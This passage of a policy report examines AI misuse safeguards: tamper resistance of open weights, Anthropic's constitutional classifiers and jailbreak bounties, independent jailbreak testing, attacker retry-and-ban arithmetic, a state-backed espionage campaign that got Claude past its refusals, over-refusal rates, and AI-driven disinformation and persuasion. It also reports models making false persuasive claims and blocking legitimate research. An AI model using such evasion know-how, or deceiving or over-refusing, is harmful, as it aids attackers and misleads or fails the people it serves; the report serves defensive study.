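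The experiment is based on a mathematical argument that the information left in a model doesn't determine how quickly an attacker can restore a dangerous ability. Rosati and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has only one weight, w, which is also its output. Harmful training sets the target output to 1, and safe training sets it to 0. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w − target)².

Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, so each update moves the weight a tenth of the way toward the target. A harmful lesson moves it from 0 to 0.1. Fifty safe lessons then each multiply the weight by 0.9, which leaves 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0005. The harmful lesson now has almost no visible effect on the output.

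An attacker then repeats the harmful lesson, also with a step size of 0.1, until the loss is no more than 0.1. The loss reaches that level when the weight is about 0.447 from its target of 1, because ½ × 0.447² is about 0.1. Each update multiplies the remaining distance by 0.9.

| What happened in training | Weight at release | Distance from 1 | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful lesson came last | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7 |
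| Fifty safe lessons followed the harmful one | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 8 |
| There was no harmful lesson | 0 | 1 | 8 |

In the first case, seven updates shrink the distance from 0.9 to 0.43, which is close enough. In the second, seven updates leave a distance of 0.478, so the attacker needs an eighth.

The harmful lesson is still detectable after the fifty safe ones. If it had taught the model to output −1 instead of 1, the weight would now be slightly below zero, so a precise enough measurement would still reveal which lesson the model had received. By that standard, the models in the first two rows contain the same information, yet their recovery times differ. The model given the safe lessons takes as long to relearn the harmful one as the model that never had it takes to learn it.

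The difference is only one update, and a real model has billions of weights that affect each other. But Rosati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model with 160 million parameters, where attackers tended to need fewer updates when the target material had come later in training.

A model can also contain no information about a task and still learn it in one update. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, the input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is the same as the input. With a weight of 0, the model always outputs 0, which gives no information about the answer. One update with a step size of 1 sets the weight to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this quickly because the input already contains all the information it needs.

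Something similar might happen in a filtered model. Even if its training data left out dangerous viruses, it included a good deal of ordinary science, which may make the missing part easy to learn. How much this helps an attacker probably depends on how closely the missing knowledge is related to what the model has already learned, and mathematics alone can't settle that. Rosati and colleagues don't claim that filtering is useless, but they argue that a guarantee of resistance has to account for how attacks proceed as well as what the developer removed.

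### What limited resistance could achieve

A safeguard that an attacker can eventually remove may still prevent accidents if it survives ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering survived such fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Hossain and colleagues tested a defense meant to preserve refusals that reduced average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks.

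Resistance might also stop people who give up easily. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and very little harmful material. Booster, a defense they tuned against this attack, cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every defense they tuned this way still let harmfulness reach at least 0.82.

Because altered models circulate freely, a safeguard has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result. If tampering costs $50,000, almost no individual criminal will pay, but one well-funded group or determined hobbyist could do it once and publish the new weights. Making tampering expensive works best when few people can afford it and also want to share the result, which is more likely for models altered to help build biological weapons than for those altered to write erotica or violent fiction.

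Safeguards that only delay tampering could still be useful. If stripping a new model of its safeguards took three months, instead of the 90 minutes that one developer claimed for Gemma 4, defenders would have that long to prepare for the unrestricted version, and the platforms that host models would have longer to decide how to respond. No independent test has yet shown a delay that long in a model that people would want to use.

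### Why filtering suits some dangers better than others

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. A model can't easily guess the details of a laboratory procedure from general reading, so removing the relevant documents leaves a gap in its knowledge. Filtering works less well on traits such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, which don't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. Some models trained on filtered text were easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behavior to learn to refuse it.

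How well filtering works also depends on how broad the subject is. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics. They don't say why, but a model may be able to work out a missing narrow topic from related ones. Removing a whole field would prevent this, but it would also make the model less useful to people who work in that field. For example, a filter aimed at biological weapons would also remove some of what a vaccine researcher wants from the model.

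It is also unclear whether filtering will work as well on the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models with no chatbot training, and they stopped training the unfiltered one once it could answer half the biology questions. A larger model might infer more of the filtered information from the documents that remain. Dangerous material also appears in many languages and in images and video, and a developer may not discover that the filter missed something until an expensive training run is over. Casper and colleagues say filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely publish enough about their filters to show why some succeed and others fail.

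Filtering training data is particularly ill-suited to preventing hacking. Breaking into a hospital's records mostly takes ordinary programming knowledge and an understanding of how software goes wrong. Both are found throughout the manuals, bug reports and code that a model learns to program from. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. A developer could remove finished attack programs from the training data, but a model that programs well could write new ones. Removing the underlying skill would make the model much less useful to the hospital's own security team, which needs to find the same flaws to repair them.

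## How well safeguards hold on hosted models

When a safeguard on a hosted model fails, the provider can repair it for every user at once. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, which led to the export controls and the shutdown. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier that the company said blocked this jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time.

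A provider can also notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. An attacker therefore has to get past several defenses, often many times, without being noticed. Skilled testers still jailbreak even the best-defended models. This now takes them hours instead of minutes for the most dangerous subjects, but safeguards for other models and subjects have improved much less.

### Classifiers built from written rules

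Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's defense against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

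One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway through.

The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a subject. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct help with many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Getting one answer past the safeguards would not help him much, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give him a model without safeguards.

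Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success at first, but it was caused by a programming error that let the system keep sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it.

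This prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The researchers then trained a less restrictive version and ran automated tests on it with jailbreak attempts left out of its training. It refused over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. The new version raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power to run. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the version that added few refusals on ordinary traffic.

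A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a design that needs much less computation. It has two stages, like the system that screens hacking requests to Fable 5.1. The first stage, called a probe, adds almost no computation because it reads internal activity that the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which examines the answer together with the request.

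The researchers paid testers to attack this design and three others. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the earlier design | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 percent | 0.073 percent |
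| One classifier that sees both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 percent | 0.038 percent |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 28 percent | 0.036 percent |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 percent | 0.050 percent |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design, testers found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. The drop in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in security over the other new designs is less certain because the testers found so few flaws. If the final design were no better than the one above it in the table, they would have expected about 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

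The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares its 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 study, but its own figure for the earlier design is 0.073 percent. The bounty program also did not attract every capable attacker. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

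### What independent testers find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks hosted models with their developers' cooperation. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. But on another, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

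Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely between models, and between subjects within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into the model's defenses. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to safeguard, because a developer can block more requests without inconveniencing many people.

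Human hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

Hacking safeguards have been easier to break than the best biological ones. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its defenses, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

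AISI had similar results with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent to look for software flaws and build attacks. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up more. The testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see immediately how the classifiers rated each attempt. Criminals have neither advantage, so they would probably need longer.

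A test in July 2026 seems to contradict this. The nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no such jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, or for Fable 5. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each model, built by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques.

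| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Both findings about GPT-5.6 can be true because FAR.AI tried known techniques, while AISI's experts developed new ones with inside information. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet will probably fail against the two stronger models, but a skilled team with enough time may well succeed. FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum that every leading model should pass. Two of the four failed it, although other developers had already found ways to stop the same attacks.

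A jailbroken model may also be less useful than one with its safeguards switched off. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and gave it difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. But jailbreaks don't always reduce a model's ability much. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak found, compared with 83.6 percent without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time at first and never after OpenAI's fixes.

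### Trying again and again

OpenAI has since made the model itself harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that in its own hacking tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve attempts on Astra for the classifiers to catch. Even a very small failure rate can be a problem if an attacker can keep trying.

If one attempt in 1,000 gets past all the safeguards and the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That chance rises to about 95 percent after 3,000 attempts.

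Actual failure rates can be much higher. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes tests in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, or about 3.4 per 100 attempts. At that average rate, 20 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Account bans change the calculation because each failure now carries a risk. Suppose the provider closes the account after 1 percent of failed attempts. On any given attempt, the attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of success and about a 1 percent chance of losing the account. A ban is therefore about ten times as likely to come first, and the attacker's chance of succeeding before it does is

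0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9 percent.

The attacker can open another account and start again. The last column of the table shows how many accounts the attacker would need to get back to the original 63 percent chance.

| Failed attempts that lead to a ban | Chance of success before the account closes | Accounts needed for about a 63 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 percent | 10 |
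| 1 in 20 | 2 percent | 50 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5 percent | 200 |

Bans are more effective when accounts are harder to replace. Someone who needs only a new email address for each account can replace 50 of them with little trouble. If each account requires a different payment card or proof of identity, most people will give up, though an intelligence agency may not.

OpenAI sends accounts that pass a risk threshold to a more thorough automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then restrict the account, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban them, but it doesn't ban people automatically for every blocked request. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

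Long projects give the provider more chances to intervene. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with its models takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needs 50 and each independently has a 90 percent chance of getting through, all 50 will get through about 0.5 percent of the time. Even a fairly weak monitor can catch an attacker who makes repeated requests. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of cases in a difficult set of hacking examples and 94.8 percent in biology. If the hacking monitor missed each request independently at that rate, it would miss five in a row about once in 3,600 times.

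All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. Someone who has failed 50 times may have learned what to change, so the 51st attempt is more likely to work. Or all 50 may have failed for the same reason, so trying again is pointless. A universal jailbreak also removes much of the protection that comes from a long project needing many requests, because an attack that gets one request past the safeguards will probably work on the next one too. This is why developers spend so much effort looking for universal jailbreaks, and why it matters how quickly they fix them.

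### An espionage campaign that got through

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. That November, the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had got past Claude's refusals and used the model against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

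Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities.

Refusal training failed in this case. Account monitoring did detect the campaign, but too late for some of the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, no provider would have seen the campaign. Even though it was state-backed, the group used a monitored American service. It may have thought that Claude's ability was worth the risk of discovery, or that it could avoid discovery for long enough.

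Outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish regular reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking and influence operations. These reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that providers stop some of it, but they can't show what share is stopped, because a company can report only what it detects and chooses which cases to publish. A rise in closed accounts could mean more misuse or better detection.

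The 80.6 percent figure for OpenAI's hacking monitor doesn't fill this gap. The test examples came from real traffic, OpenAI's own investigations and cases people made up. They would not include a kind of attack that nobody at the company had noticed or imagined.

### The cost of false alarms

A provider can catch more misuse by blocking more borderline requests. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. It lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

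False alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones even when a classifier rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a provider receives a million requests and ten of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A system that blocks 0.05 percent of requests, as Anthropic's newest classifiers do, will block 500. Even if it catches all ten attempts, 490 of the 500 blocked requests, or 98 percent, will be harmless.

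One refusal in 2,000 requests hardly matters to most users, but false alarms are likely to be concentrated among chemists, biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work most resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Refusals can also do harm, as when they blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems.

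OpenAI's biology tests give a rough idea of how refusal training has shifted. They measure the models' own responses, before any classifier steps in.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless advanced biology requests wrongly refused | 30 percent | 1 percent |
| Most dangerous requests that got an unsafe response | 3.9 percent | 5.7 percent |

Out of 100 requests of each kind, the newer model would answer about 29 more harmless ones and give about two more unsafe responses. This looks like a good trade if the classifiers catch most of the extra unsafe responses, but much worse if one of those responses gives real help to someone making a weapon. The right balance depends on how much harm a missed request can do, so it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms for biological weapons than for phishing.

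Developers can sometimes avoid part of this trade-off by choosing a better rule. Like Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for flaws. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Programmers have their own products' source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule is imperfect, because some defenders have to examine software whose source code they can't get, and attackers can read the source code of open-source programs.

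### Where a blocked user can go

Even a perfect safeguard protects only the model it is built into. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks at about $58 each. A provider can't close a user's account at another company, and someone banned from every hosted model could still use open-weight ones.

An attacker who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one gets hacking capabilities that are several months behind. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made this comparison before OpenAI released Astra, which may have widened the gap again.

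The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that considers marginal risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The most important of its four scores is zero if existing tools, including less protected models, work as well as the jailbroken model. The same jailbreak could therefore get a lower rating each year as open-weight models improve, even if the hosted model's safeguards failed just as badly.

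Good safeguards on the most capable hosted models can still give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A universal jailbreak for a newly released model can end that period before an open-weight model catches up.

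## Disinformation: does defense keep pace?

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Whoever runs a campaign has to produce the material, distribute it and get people to believe it. AI has made production very cheap. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to distribute the material and convince people, and on whether defenders can tell fakes from real material.

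### What a campaign runs short of

In March 2023, days after someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, Kapoor and Narayanan questioned whether the expected wave of AI disinformation would come, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of writing lies doesn't limit influence operations. A lie has no effect until people see it, and reaching them takes followers, advertising money or help from someone with an audience.

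Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 on writing and $90,000 on distribution. If AI makes the writing free and the campaign spends the savings on distribution, it reaches about 11 percent more people. If it had instead spent $90,000 on writing and $10,000 on distribution, it would reach ten times as many.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought spam might work the same way. They cite a paper arguing that spammers make their messages less convincing on purpose. A spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, and anyone who answers an absurd email is more likely to pay. A better-written email could bring in more replies from people who later back out.

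Their evidence was that models nearly as capable as LLaMA had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside research. They did know of many careless uses, such as a news site's error-filled financial advice and a flood of machine-written stories sent to a science fiction magazine. They said they could be wrong, and that the months after the leak would be a good test. They made an exception for personalized conversation, which can persuade people much better than a single message sent to everyone. They thought this was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud.

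### Influence operations since then

There are now documented cases of AI-assisted disinformation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write news stories for them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives aimed almost 100 of these stories at small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of them.

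This operation complicates the distribution argument. The operatives had no audience of their own, so they relied on real news outlets and needed articles convincing enough for editors to accept. Good writing can therefore help with distribution when someone with an audience judges it. But the operation produced only about 100 articles in 15 months, which a few human writers could have managed. AI probably helped more with fluent English and believable identities than with volume.

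Other operations produced far more and seem to have achieved little. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed campaign that targeted American, Israeli and French elections together in early October. It used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, boosted by more than 1,000 automated accounts. Graphika, a firm that studies social networks, examined three China-linked groups of fake accounts and found that most of the attention they received came from accounts in their own circles.

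Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail at this stage. They can do much better if an influencer or politician shares their material, and AI may make that more likely by giving such people more of it to choose from.

Some researchers expect AI to get around the problem by imitating a whole community. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of swarms, groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. Ordinary bots repeat a message, but the members of a swarm could join a local forum, chat about football for months and then all start posting doubts about the same election result. Readers might mistake this for local opinion. The swarm would still have to get its accounts past the platform's checks and into groups that people care about.

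There is little evidence yet of AI swarms working at scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, describes their full capabilities as emerging rather than entrenched. According to the study, a shortage of training data in some languages may hold back fully automated campaigns. The same shortage can make moderation software worse in those languages, so it doesn't clearly favor attackers or defenders.

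### The 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 3, 2026 were a test of a different kind of campaign, one that paid to reach its audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 ads made with AI, backed by more than $187 million in spending, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. One ad showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

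Both men won. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists thought the ads were often too absurd to work. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking the ads he saw were clearly fake, but couldn't recall anything else about them.

These ads reached people easily, so distribution can't be the only limit on a campaign. Voters also have to believe the material and care about it. But many of the ads were closer to cartoons than to forgeries, so the election is weaker evidence of how voters would respond to a realistic fake that they take for genuine footage. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell such fakes from real footage.

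The result also can't show that the ads had no effect. If they had persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from the Democrat to the Republican, the margin would have narrowed by one percentage point. Nobody would have noticed that shift in a landslide that polls had predicted, but it would decide a close race. Republicans were also facing discontented voters, and there was no comparable election without AI ads.

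Strong defenses are not a good explanation for the quiet election. CNA notes that the US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation among the federal government, the states and industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up units to watch for harmful election content, but Saifuddin thought it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked, because researchers depend on social media companies for the data. Some operations may also come to light later.

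### Moderation by machine

Social media platforms decide what most people see, so their moderation is the main defense against the spread of disinformation. In a 2023 interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), LeCun defended Meta's record on hate speech. He said that Facebook's automatic detection had caught about 25 percent of it five years earlier, that the company was taking down 95 percent automatically by 2022, and that the improvement was entirely due to AI.

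The older software needed many labeled examples in every language. This left Facebook with poor detection and too few moderators in some countries where ethnic groups were fighting. Newer models improved defensive AI by learning from text in many languages at once, so they needed few examples to apply what they had learned in one language to another.

But the 95 percent figure covered only the hate speech Facebook acted on. It was the share of those posts that the company's software found before any user reported them. If a platform has 2,000 hateful posts and removes 100, of which its software found 95 and users reported five, the rate is 95 percent even though 1,900 posts remain. According to estimates in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, made public in 2021, the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Both figures could be accurate,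 but the second is more relevant to people who see the posts.

Meta has since chosen to moderate less. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and announced that its software would focus on illegal and severe violations. For milder ones, the company would generally wait for a user to complain. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. CNA adds that Meta and other platforms have cut their safety teams. Meta scaled back because it had decided that broader enforcement wasn't worth the errors and complaints, not because its software had become worse at finding hate speech. LeCun doesn't account for such decisions in his argument for defensive AI.

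Disinformation is also harder to moderate than hate speech. Moderators can often spot a slur from a post's wording, but a false report of a closed polling station reads exactly like a true one. Haugen, quoted in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), points out that a propagandist can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get through. AI can do this at almost no cost. Moderators also see little of what people send each other on private messaging apps.

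Defense is still keeping pace in distribution, in the sense that most known operations reach few real readers. This is probably due more to the scarcity of human attention than to moderation. Kapoor and Narayanan were therefore largely right about mass-produced posts, even though the malicious uses they couldn't find in 2023 have since appeared. They made an exception for personalized conversation, which needs separate treatment.

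### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. Others discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot instead, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

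The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift toward the assigned position, in points |
|---|---|
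| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people from the various groups.

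The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

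Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. This is worrying for anyone who expects the truth to win on its merits, because most participants couldn't catch the AI's false claims as a well-informed opponent might.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers knew the subject well because their firm had previously raised money for the charity. The result shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they report in a survey, although giving away a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

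### From a paid study to a real campaign

When the researchers surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Even a small lasting effect from one chat is notable. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that over such a period.

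A real campaign would also struggle to hold people's attention. The participants were paid, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign messaged a million people, 1 percent of them might stay for a full conversation. If the AI moved those 10,000 people by 13 points, the average shift across the million would be 0.13 points. By the time of the later survey, it would be about 0.02 points. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a message's reach usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

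Those who already have people's attention are in a better position. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that biased its chatbot's answers would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Open-weight models would help by giving people an alternative, but most users would have to switch to one.

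According to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert operators have also begun using AI to chat with voters and other people by text. Kapoor and Narayanan expected this use to matter most, so their 2023 essay identified the threat better than its skeptical tone suggests. No one knows how well these conversations work outside experiments, where people may ignore a stranger's texts about immigration or, if they are lonely, keep replying for weeks.

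### Do refusals help?

Refusal training does little against persuasion because a persuasive argument, like a phishing email, usually looks harmless. All the models in the experiments were hosted, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers got them to persuade people by instructing them to provide information, a request that political parties, charities and students make every day. If a model refused to argue for a policy, an influence operation could still ask it for a neutral summary of the facts on one side.

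The Iranian operation had the same advantage. A request for a news article about relations between Iran and the United States is unremarkable, and the deception lay in the reporters' invented names and the purpose of the articles. OpenAI could catch the operation because the operators used ChatGPT. If they had used a downloaded model, an editor or an outside researcher would have had to notice that the reporters didn't exist.

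Refusals can stop more disinformation when the request itself contains the falsehood. A model can refuse to announce the wrong date for an election or draw an identifiable official burning ballots, and few honest users would be worse off. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Yet Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that some chatbots were still making fake election images in October. Companies haven't fully used even the refusals that would barely affect honest users.

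Developers could also train persuasive models to be accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Training for accuracy would protect ordinary users from a chatbot's mistakes. But it wouldn't stop someone from fine-tuning an open-weight model to lie, and propagandists can mislead people with carefully chosen facts anyway.

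### Correcting false beliefs

AI can check facts much faster than people can. Hackenburg and colleagues used a program that picked out each factual claim in a conversation and searched the web for evidence about it. At 15 minutes per claim, a person would need more than nine hours to check the 37 claims the AI made in a 14-minute conversation. An AI fact-checker can keep up with another AI's output, at least where it can see that output, but no fact-checker is present in a private chat unless a participant asks for help.

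Automated checking is most reliable for old falsehoods. The rumors in the Brennan Center's tests had been circulating for years, so plenty of published evidence contradicted them. If someone invents a fire at a polling station on the morning of an election, a search may turn up only the rumor. Saifuddin notes that falsehoods just before a vote leave little time for correction, especially if they concern how to vote. An election office that can quickly publish the correct information would help more in these cases than a better model.

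Corrective dialogue goes further than checking a claim. The AI asks a person what they believe and why, then responds to their particular reasons. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, such conversations reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had considered such beliefs almost impossible to change.

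But the method can also spread false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also led by Costello, in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. The technique depends on patience and a large supply of relevant details, and propagandists can use it as well as defenders. Defenders also have a harder time attracting the people they want to reach, because a person who distrusts official sources is unlikely to seek out an official chatbot for correction, while a propagandist can offer that person company or entertainment.

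AI seems to have helped disinformation and the defenses against it by similar amounts, and there is no good evidence that defensive AI is ahead. For now, people are protected because they are inattentive and stubborn, which also frustrates honest campaigners, and because the effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. This protection would be weaker against an AI companion that someone talked to every day.

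### Why detectors accuse so many people

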